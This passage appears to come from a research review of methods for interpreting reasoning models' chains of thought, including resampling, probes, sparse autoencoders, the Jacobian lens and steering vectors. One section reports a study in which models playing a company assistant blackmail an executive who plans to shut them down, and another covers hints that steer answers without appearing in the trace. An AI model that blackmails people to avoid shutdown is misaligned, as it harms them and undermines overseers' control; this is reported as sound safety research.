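Attention alone does not show influence, so another experiment kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how much the token probabilities of each later sentence changed. These masking scores agreed only weakly with the resampling scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

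Lee and colleagues then checked whether masking scores predict the links in their annotated traces. For QwQ-32B on AIME problems, the scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the nearest steps. Distance between sentences may also explain part of the agreement between masking and resampling, since neighbouring sentences are likely to score higher on both.

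But links and masking scores measure different things. If we block attention to "36 + 59 = 95" in the pens problem, the model can still predict 380, because the next step repeats the 95. The masking score for the 380 could then be low even though the link between the two steps is correct. Blocking the previous sentence may also change how the model phrases the next one, even if neither depends logically on the other. The automatic link labels also contain errors. So the comparison shows that a high masking score is poor evidence of a logical dependence, but not that masking is a bad measure of causal effects.

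Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete sentences instead of masking them. Their method, AttriCoT, treats the prompt, trace and answer as a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on earlier ones. They divide the text into units, usually sentences, and score each unit by the average log probability of its tokens. The equation for unit t is:

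score_t = c_t + (sum of b_(s,t) over the earlier units s that are present) + noise

The coefficient b_(s,t) is the importance of unit s for unit t. To estimate it, the researchers delete each unit in turn, run the remaining text through the model once, and fit the equations. If "95 × 4 = 380" scores −0.1 with the full text and −0.9 without "36 + 59 = 95", the importance is 0.8. If they delete only one unit at a time, an ordinary fit just returns these differences. Fitting the equations adds information only when several units are missing at once, and including deletions of pairs improved the results only slightly.

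AttriCoT is attractive mainly because it needs only one forward pass per unit, while resampling needs perhaps 100 full continuations. To test it, Wei and colleagues deleted the units that it ranked highest for a later unit and measured how far the later unit's log probability fell. AttriCoT beat masking in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, though by very little on logic puzzles. The test favours AttriCoT, because its scores also come from deleting text and measuring log probability. Language models that ranked the units by reading them did much worse than both AttriCoT and masking, which again suggests that importance is hard to judge from the text.

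AttriCoT can explain why a sentence was likely given the text before it, but it cannot show what the model would have written if an earlier sentence had been different, because it keeps the later text fixed.

### Models repair their traces

When the model is free to continue, it may undo the researcher's edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measured how often this happens. They used 600 mathematics problems that all nine of their open models had solved, cut each trace at five points, and made one of seven edits, such as adding a correct step from another model, inserting random characters, or adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. They sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five were correct.

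The models nearly always recovered from edits to their reasoning, though the smallest did so less often. They often wrote "Wait" and returned to the problem. Early edits did more harm than later ones. Inserting a random Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the average trace by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that reasoning models can ignore or redo one bad step, but weak evidence that the original step did not matter, because the models could already solve every problem and six of the seven edits left the rest of the earlier trace intact.

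The exception was a paraphrase of the whole trace up to the cut, which lowered accuracy most consistently. The paraphrase also removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style. Doubt appeared in 7.6% of the sentences that followed, compared with 15.3% in ordinary traces. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. They tested this more directly on logic problems by adding "Wait" after each edit. This raised robustness by up to 20.5 percentage points when the edit had switched to an unrelated topic, but by at most about one point after a wrong step or a false fact. So an added "Wait" seems to help a model return to the question more than it helps it find an error, though there was little room for improvement where models already recovered almost every time.

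Repair is also a problem for resampling. If the model drops an idea at sentence 10 and brings it back at sentence 15, the original sentence looks unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample each time the idea returns. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds needed to eliminate its idea, and they measure its importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

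The researchers applied this method to a test in which a model acts as a company's AI assistant and learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them barely changed the outcome (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence had seemed similarly important.

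The result for plans may be inflated. A model that has decided against blackmail is unlikely to mention a blackmail plan again, so the plan's absence may result from the decision rather than cause it. The same bias would probably exaggerate the effect of survival sentences too, so the finding that their effect is tiny is harder to dismiss. But that finding concerns the written reasoning, and Macar and colleagues do not claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no part in the underlying computation.

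### Text the model would not have written

A handwritten edit may have little effect because the model treats it as out of place. Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as an ethical concern or another option. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's other traces. On average, all three kinds had effects near zero. The researchers also resampled at the chosen point until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour.

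In the blackmail traces, the model continued as if the text had not changed after 11.4% of its own sentences, compared with 24.5% to 27.6% of the inserted ones. The researchers matched meanings only by an automatic similarity score, so the model's own sentences may also have been more specific to the situation. Even so, a handwritten edit that has no effect is poor evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter. Resampling, however, cannot test a sentence the model would almost never write.

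Macar and colleagues also used the model's own text to study hints that its reasoning trace doesn't mention. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

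So the text alone can carry the influence of a hint that it never mentions. This supports the view that an incomplete trace can still help produce the answer. The gradual rise is less informative, since copying more of any trace that ends in option B should make B more likely. A hint can also determine the answer before the reasoning starts. When Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B moral questions with a suggested verdict, the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. Only 15% of its traces contained a consequential step, compared with 58% without the suggestion.

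### From the text to the computation

If changing the written 95 changes the final answer, later passes must have read the 95 or something that depends on it, but this doesn't show how they used it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares text edits with activation patching on the same steps to try to get closer to the internal process.

Their problems are chains of two to six lookups among made-up words, with all the facts in the prompt. The model writes down the result of each lookup. For every step, they built a second version of the problem in which that lookup gives a different word, so they knew in advance what the final answer should become. They then either replaced the word in the trace or left the text unchanged and patched in the activations from the second version at the same position.

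In Qwen3-4B, text edits produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for patches at layer 8 and 11.3% for patches at random positions. The gap between text edits and layer 8 patches was 20.2 percentage points on the shortest reasoning chains and 6.6 on the longest. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its written steps.

The gap may partly reflect a weakness of the patches. Replacing a word changes the activations at every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the lower layers unchanged, so later positions can still get information about the original word from those layers. Even when the researchers patched the underlying fact in the prompt, the predicted answer appeared only 83% of the time. If that is about the most a patch can achieve, 76.9% is close to the maximum, and the written steps matter nearly as much as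 the text edits suggest.

Results from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B support their concern better. Its success rate with patches fell from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains, while text edits scored 9 to 19 points higher than patches at every length. The smaller model may rely less on what it writes as the chain gets longer, but it also has more chances to make an unrelated mistake after the patch.

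The patches also show roughly in which layers the model reads a written step. They had an effect in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-4B but none from layer 20 of 36 onwards, which suggests that later positions had already received the relevant information from lower layers. However, looking up a word is much simpler than arithmetic, and the experiment does not show what the model does with the word after reading it.

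## Reading the hidden activations

Patching shows whether later computation depends on an activation, but researchers first need some idea of what the activation contains. They use probes, SAEs and a newer group of tools called lenses to try to find this out while the network runs normally.

All of these tools read activations that the network computes from the text alone, so anything a researcher decodes with them could in principle be worked out from the words. Reading the activations is most informative when it reveals something the text does not state, such as a sum the model has calculated but not written. At the least, it should do better than reading the text.

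### Whether an answer is right

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the answers a model reaches partway through a trace are right. They used QwQ-32B and five models distilled from R1. They cut each trace where phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, and had a Gemini model find and grade the answer in each piece. The probe's input was the last layer's activations at the final token of each piece.

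The main score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K (school word problems), 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The best score, above 0.9 for a larger model on AIME, comes from only 104 answers to 25 problems. Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly to logic puzzles. One trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on the logic puzzles, close to guessing, so it had not learned a general signal of correctness.

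Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict correctness before the model had written the answer. On MATH, the predictions were 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% accurate at best. About 77% of the answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have scored about 77%. The AUROC, which this imbalance does not inflate, also rose as the answer approached.

Some of the signal may come from the wording. A trace that is going badly often sounds hesitant, and the probe reads the last layer at the end of a piece, where the network prepares its next word. The probe may therefore partly detect that the model is about to write "wait". Probes on an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did much worse, which may mean that reasoning training strengthens the signal. But the chat model processed its own short answers, so the difference could also come from the text. Giving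 both models the same traces would be a fairer comparison.

In another test on MATH, stopping the model once the probe's confidence reached 85% cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has this information and fails to use it. But the model may be unable to use it, because other parts of the network may not read the signal the probe found.

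### Which steps matter

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which sentences of a trace the model needs. They used five open models and kept only math problems that the model solved with reasoning but usually failed without it. They removed sentences that gave the answer away, and cut each trace at the earliest point from which the model could still answer.

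They then deleted sentences one at a time, starting with those that a gradient-based score ranked as least influential. They kept a deletion if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was still something the model might plausibly write. On average, 18% to 31% of the sentences remained, depending on the model and dataset. Deleting in random order worked nearly as well, leaving 22% to 33%, and did better than the gradient scores in one of ten comparisons. An order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro left 31% to 43%, which agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that importance is hard to judge by reading.

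The probes had to tell surviving sentences from those that the gradient scores had ruled out at the start. They were right at least 80% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Several comparisons suggest what they rely on:

- With activations from the sentence alone, without the preceding trace, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points.
- A regression on length, position, arithmetic content and similar surface features did better than guessing but much worse than the probe.
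- Probes on a network with random weights also beat guessing, but did worse than those on trained networks.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text and classified each sentence, was right at most 60% of the time.

Nikankin and colleagues take the last comparison as a sign that the text alone is probably not enough. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, while Gemini was given none. When they trained a small text model, ModernBERT, on the labels, it came closer to the probe's performance but did not match it.

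In a further experiment, a second model read the first model's trace, and probes on the second model's activations predicted the first model's important sentences just as well. Importance therefore seems easy to extract from the activations of any capable model that reads the trace, which counts against the idea that a model has private knowledge of which sentences matter. The task was also easier than it sounds, because sentences deleted in the later stage, which probably included many borderline cases, received no label.

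### What kind of step the model is writing

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), Jeong, Hwang and colleagues tested whether activations reflect the type of reasoning step. They used eight types, including recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts, and arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the steps in traces from two Qwen models and a Gemma model. On a sample of 84 steps, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 76% of the time.

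For each type, they found the direction that separates its average activation from the average of the rest. On new steps, these directions worked best in the middle layers. Wording and position explained only part of the result. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only a step's position in the trace had an average AUROC of 0.72. A classifier given only which words the step contained scored 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the activations.

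Jeong and colleagues also selected steps containing words that usually go with a different type, such as a calculation that includes "recall". The AUROC was still 0.92. It was also at least 0.92 when they compared only steps from similar positions in the trace. A step's type remained readable when the step contained a factual error, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.97 for error-free steps from the same traces.

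These controls make it unlikely that the directions only detect cue words. The directions could still reflect other information in the text, because word counts ignore word order and everything before the step. GPT-5 also assigned the labels by reading the text. The network probably keeps track of what kind of step it is writing, which would help it predict the next word. The controls don't test whether it uses these directions to choose or carry out the step.

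### How researchers choose "reasoning features"

An SAE produces tens of thousands of unlabeled features. To find those connected with reasoning, researchers usually pick features that are much more active in one kind of text than in another.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, first posted in 2025, used an SAE with 65,536 features on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They chose ten words that R1 uses much more often than ordinary written solutions do and that suggest doubt, reflection or exploration. They then scored each feature:

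score = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. A feature that responds equally to only two words has an H of 0.30, which multiplies the first term by 0.43.

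Galichin and colleagues manually checked the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46. They report that these features exist only in models trained to reason, and that amplifying some of them lengthens traces and can raise accuracy. But they chose features that were active around certain words, and in the manual check they favoured those that make reasoning-related words more likely. A feature that only tracked R1's habit of writing "wait" could have been selected, and it would also be absent from models without that habit.

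### Inserting a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this problem directly. They took passages of 64 tokens from two collections of reasoning text and from ordinary web text, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on web text) / (pooled standard deviation)

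The top 100 features became the candidates. For each one, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them, usually three, into web passages. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the one with the largest effect. A feature counted as sensitive to tokens if the insertion raised its activation with an effect size (d) of at least 0.2.

Across 14 main set-ups, which combined three models, several layers and the two collections, 45% to 90% of the candidates were sensitive to tokens. Eight further set-ups with other models and ranking methods widened the range to 43% to 96%. But a d of 0.2 is a small effect. The share with a large effect (0.8 or more) was 23% to 66% in the main set-ups and only 1% to 8% in two older Gemma models.

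Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples to the remaining candidate features. For each feature, it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects, wrote passages that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that activation. None of the 248 features tested in the main set-ups survived, nor did any in the other eight set-ups.

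One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active where a trace split a task into parts. It was also active on descriptions of packing china and ironing shirts that used words such as "separately" and "individually", but inactive on a reworded calculation of the time between 10:30 and noon.

In six set-ups, Ma and colleagues also compared the top 100 features from the two reasoning collections and found only 11 to 32 in common. The lists should overlap much more if these features tracked reasoning in general.

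The new tests included the SAE of Galichin and colleagues, where 77% and 59% of the candidate features were sensitive to tokens. But these candidates were chosen by a different rule than Galichin and colleagues' 46 features, so the results do not directly refute the findings about those 46.

### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might pick out cue words. They model an activation during reasoning as:

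h = a·v + b·g

Here v is a fixed direction for a cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The term b·g represents everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another. It is random, spread evenly over n other directions, and has an average squared length of b².

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the feature activations, with a weight λ. If the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, the best solution is simple. Every coordinate shrinks by λ/2, and any coordinate smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. The theorem gives a limit on how much of the varying part survives:

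surviving energy ≤ b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

The function φ is the standard bell curve. Suppose λ = 0.2b, so that the cut-off is 0.1b. With n = 100, each direction typically has a size of 0.1b, which equals the cut-off, so u = 1 and at most 48% of the energy survives. With n = 900, the typical size is 0.033b, so u = 3 and at most 0.3% survives. The exact expression in the proof gives about 15% and 0.04%. A cue of strength b would shrink only to 0.9b and keep 81% of its energy.

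Many newer SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest coordinates instead of using a penalty, and a similar theorem applies to them. If such an SAE keeps ten coordinates and n = 900, it preserves at most 19% of the varying energy.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the variation is spread evenly, which leaves no recurring pattern for a dictionary to learn. Real reasoning presumably has many such patterns, and an SAE with 65,536 features could give the common ones their own directions. The SAE of Galichin and colleagues reproduced 84% of the variance in the activations with about 85 active features per token, although the other 16% may be what matters for reasoning. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

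### Is the definition too strict?

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, does not respond to typical reasoning phrases in other text, and stays active when the reasoning is reworded. No feature met all three criteria, so their conclusion depends heavily on whether the criteria are fair.

There are good reasons to think it is too strict. Working out step by step how to pack china is arguably a form of reasoning, so a feature for splitting up tasks should be active there. Inserting "wait" into a web page might also cause the network to represent a change of mind, and the feature would then be right to respond. Some of the paraphrases changed more than the wording, including one that turned a first-person plan for a subtraction problem into a short summary of how to solve it. A thorough search can probably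 find exceptions for almost any feature, so it would help to run the same search on features for plainer concepts, such as a city or a colour, and see how many pass.

The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so a feature that tracks a long derivation would have little to respond to. Of the models tested, only R1-Distill-Llama-8B had been trained to write long traces.

Still, the definition suits the claim it is meant to test. A feature said to represent backtracking should be active even when the model backtracks in unusual words, so failure on a faithful paraphrase counts against the label. The results are good evidence against giving single features such labels on the basis of contrast alone. They are much weaker evidence that SAEs contain nothing about reasoning, since the relevant information could be spread over many features, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. *Beyond Token Scale*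 (2026) trains SAEs on chunks of text instead of single tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

A lens turns an activation vector from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words. The oldest version, the logit lens, takes the step that converts the network's final vector into token scores and applies it directly to a vector from an earlier layer. This works well in late layers but poorly in early ones, which represent information differently. The tuned lens corrects for this with a map trained to match the network's final prediction, but it tends to show results the network hasn't computed yet. In the pens problem, it might show 380 at a layer where the network has only computed 95.

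Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced Anthropic's alternative, the Jacobian lens. They measured how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the last layer's vector at that position and later ones:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) over 1,000 prompts and all positions t and t′ ≥ t

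To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the network's usual final conversion into word scores. A word ranks high if the activation generally makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later.

Averaging over many contexts removes most of the effects that are specific to one context and keeps the concept. For example, in a question about how many legs a spider has, the activation for "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely. In most other contexts it does not, but it often makes the word "spider" more likely.

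The lens can reveal steps that appear nowhere in the text. When Claude Opus 4.5 read "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 several layers later, and finally 49. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

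Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations act as a "workspace", a small set of contents that the model can report, hold in mind and use for many purposes. The name comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. The representations account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see "several points of close similarity" with the human workspace, while Gurnee and colleagues note that a forward pass lacks the brain's feedback loops. For explaining how models reason, whether the model computes with the listed words matters more than its similarity to the brain.

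### Checking the readouts

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly an activation pointed along the lens directions for two words, then exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model normally answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

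Here the swap changed the output to a word other than the one swapped in. This is more convincing than making the model say the swapped-in word, because each lens direction is by definition one that makes its word more likely. The "ant" direction might still have contained a little of the answer "6". But swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the network looked up the number of legs afterwards. The lens also has an advantage over the trained alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues criticised, because nobody fitted it to these questions.

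Another experiment tested whether the lens directions matter more than other directions. Gurnee and colleagues found a vector for each concept by averaging activations over suitable prompts, without using the lens. They then split each vector into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The table shows how often a swap had the intended effect.

| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
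|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the separate vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens part accounted for only about 6% to 15% of the vector's variance but produced most of the effect. This is good evidence that the model uses it, at least for these short prompts.

The readouts can mislead. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name an author who wrote in that language, but not when it was to continue the passage. So a word can appear in the lens without playing a part in the task. The lens can also miss information the model uses. The model can break lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appear in the lens.

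The lens also lists only single tokens, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Swaps worked poorly for number words, which is a concern for studying arithmetic. The network may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens directions for them may be inaccurate. Activation patching separately supports the arithmetic example above, since it showed that the intermediate results mattered at the same depths.

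An October 2026 refinement, the J++ lens, deals with some of the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations into clusters, compute a separate average for each, and combine the averages with learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. They also compute the gradients differently and filter out spurious words. They report that the new lens shows intermediate steps more reliably than the original, but call the work preliminary. Filtering could make a list of words look more sensible without making it more accurate, so swaps remain the better test.

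The method also works on open models. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on one, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code and lenses.

### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words such as "95", "total" and "multiply" doesn't show how the words relate, so some researchers train a language model to describe activations in sentences. In one design, they insert an activation vector into the describing model's input in place of a word, ask a question about it, and train the model on cases where they know the answer. Another design adds a second model that has to rebuild the original vector from the description alone, which penalises descriptions that leave out too much.

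The describing model is good at producing plausible text, so it may invent details. If the vector contains only "95" and "addition", it may still write that the model is adding two numbers of pens and plans to multiply by the price, some of which could be a guess from context. Requiring that the vector be rebuilt from the description helps only partly, since an invented detail may do little harm to the reconstruction. Better checks are to give the describing model a vector from another problem and see whether its description changes, and to compare its description with that of a model given only the text.

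Something similar can happen when a model describes its own activations. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations, then wrote the start of its reply, in which it claimed to have detected one. They had planted nothing, but the most likely next word was "elephant". The reply was false but not arbitrary, because the lens showed "elephant" near the top of its list while the model was reading the prompt. When they planted the direction for "lightning" in the activations at that stage, the model reported lightning, and it reported the planted concept in most trials.

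So a description can name something that is present and still be wrong about where it came from or what it does. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that such descriptions rarely linked a behaviour to its cause.

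## Changing the hidden activations

A probe or a lens can suggest which activations matter to a model's reasoning, and researchers can test this by steering, patching or ablating those activations. These interventions can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the proposed explanation, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on which other interventions the researchers tried for comparison.

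### Building a steering vector for backtracking

A reasoning model backtracks when it drops its current approach and tries another, often after writing "wait". Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built vectors that control this behaviour in three models distilled from R1. The models wrote traces for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the stretches in which they backtracked. At each layer, the researchers then computed:

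v = (average activation in backtracking stretches) − (average activation over all traces)

Subtracting one average from the other cancels anything they have in common. If activations had only two coordinates and the averages were (3, 1) and (2, 1), v would be (1, 0). The first average includes the token just before each stretch, where the model may be selecting the change of approach. The researchers also scaled v to the length of the overall average activation, which is √5 (about 2.24) in this example, so adding v makes a large change.

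To choose a layer, they used gradients to estimate how much adding v at each layer would change the next-token probabilities. They chose the layer with the largest effect, but skipped early layers where the vectors resembled particular token embeddings. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this was layer 12 of 32. During generation, they added v to the residual stream at that layer to get more backtracking, or subtracted it to get less.

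This worked on 50 new tasks, and similar vectors controlled how often the models expressed uncertainty or tested examples. These results are good evidence that the vectors control the behaviors, but the researchers compared steered traces with unsteered ones, not with traces steered in unrelated directions. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty also overlapped, so steering one behavior probably changes the other. Some of GPT-4o's labels were also wrong.

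### What a successful push leaves open

Steering along a direction can change a model's behavior even if that direction rarely causes the behavior in normal use. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model backtracks whenever x + 0.5y is more than 1, where x measures evidence of an error and y measures how hesitant the text sounds. In ordinary traces y stays below 0.2, so nearly all backtracking comes from x. But if a researcher adds 2 to y, the model will backtrack almost everywhere.

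Adding 1 to x, or 0.5 to x and 1 to y, would have had the same effect. More generally, if a behaviour depends on w·h, where h is the activation vector and w is a fixed direction, then adding v to h changes w·h by w·v. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a vast number of vectors v give the same w·v. A difference of averages can easily produce the wrong one, because it contains everything that tends to accompany backtracking, including the tone of the text.

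The model may also have other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, and steering along one direction won't reveal them. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the behaviour depends on it, though a backup mechanism can hide the effect of the removal, as with the two copies A and B.

Changing activations can also have side effects that make it harder to explain a change in performance. Galichin and colleagues report that amplifying their SAE features raised benchmark scores by 2.2% and made traces 20.5% longer. The features may improve the reasoning, or the extra length may account for the gain. Lengthening the traces by the same amount in some other way could help separate these explanations.

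### A direction that the base model already has

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of the backtracking direction. They ran R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same traces, which the distilled model had written, and computed a vector from each model's activations at layer 10. They used activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking started, usually around the start of the previous sentence, because these gave more effective vectors than activations from the backtracking text.

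The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in these models' 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. Both vectors made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, by about the same amount, but neither did so in the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that training taught the model to use an existing representation in a new way.

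That seems plausible, but the negative result for the base model depends on counting two words. A base model that changed its approach without writing either of them would score zero. The base model also processed a trace full of "wait", so its activations could reflect a prediction that the word would appear again.

The controls were more thorough than in the earlier study. The backtracking vector beat five alternatives:

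- the average activation
- random noise
- a scaled-up copy of the model's own activations
- a vector for deductive steps
- a vector for setting up the problem

The vector also wasn't aligned with the directions that raise the output scores for "wait" or "but", so it wasn't simply making those words more likely. Vectors from later layers were aligned with those directions, and they worked less well.

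But adding random noise to the activations also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, and the text stayed coherent. Some of the backtracking may therefore be a general response to disturbed activations. The direction was also a poor detector of natural backtracking, because it was active through much of the trace and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Ward and colleagues accept that they found at most one component of the mechanism, in a single model.

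### A base model with a reasoning model's timing

The researchers behind the first backtracking vectors went on to test whether a base model could reason well if something else determined when to use each kind of step. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), they assembled a hybrid from a base model and a reasoning model:

1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its traces, about 430,000 sentences in all. They then trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 50 features instead of tens of thousands, to sort the sentences into types. The hybrid used 15 types.
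2. For each type, they trained a vector to add to the base model's activations, adjusting it until the base model found the reasoning model's own sentences of that type as likely as possible. They trained one more vector on random stretches of the traces to capture the general style.
3. The base model then wrote the solution. At each token, the reasoning model read the text so far, and the SAE picked the most active type from its activations. The software tried the matching vector at several strengths and over several spans of earlier tokens. It kept the candidate token that the reasoning model found most likely.

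The main measure is the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

The results on MATH-500 varied a great deal:

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | 10.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
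| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60% | 7.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

The base model in the last two rows is the same, Qwen2.5-32B, but its accuracy differs by four points between them, so small differences in this table mean little. On the easier GSM8K, the Llama hybrid recovered 56% of its gap. The larger Qwen models had gaps of only two to four points on this benchmark, too small for the percentage recovered to be informative.

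The pattern is clearer in a revised version of the paper, for ICML 2026, where the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap to models trained by reinforcement learning, with 5% to 12% of tokens steered, but only 11% of the gap to distilled models. Perhaps imitating a stronger model teaches a base model new abilities, while reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities it already has. In that case, R1's distilled models are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning does.

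The revision also gives an example in which the models must find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model gave a wrong answer. The hybrid made an estimate, judged it too low, and tried specific values until it reached the correct answer, 17.

### How much the reasoning model contributes

Venhoff and colleagues took the hybrid with QwQ-32B apart to see what each piece added:

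| Version | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| General style vector only | 76.8% |
| Style vector, with sentence types chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Style vector, with random directions for the types | 77.2% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

The general style vector, which carries no information about which kind of step should come next, gave 13.4 of the 21 points on its own. Using the right vectors at the right moments added 7.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. Timing therefore seems to matter, but only about a third of the improvement supports the claim that reasoning models "learn when".

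Even that third relies on a reasoning model that solves 86.4% of the problems by itself and determines where to steer, which vector to use and how strongly to apply it. These choices could carry enough information to dictate the answers, although the researchers argue that 15 vectors can't do so for hundreds of different problems. Each choice among 15 vectors carries up to log₂ 15, or 3.9, bits. Steering 60 tokens of a 500-token solution could therefore carry up to 234 bits, while a three-digit answer needs about 10.

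The hybrid is unlikely to pass answers along in code like this. A more realistic worry is the last step, in which the reasoning model picks among candidate tokens. When the base model could produce either a good step or a bad one, this choice alone may lead it to the good one. A useful comparison would be to let the reasoning model choose among tokens proposed by the *unsteered* base model at the same positions.

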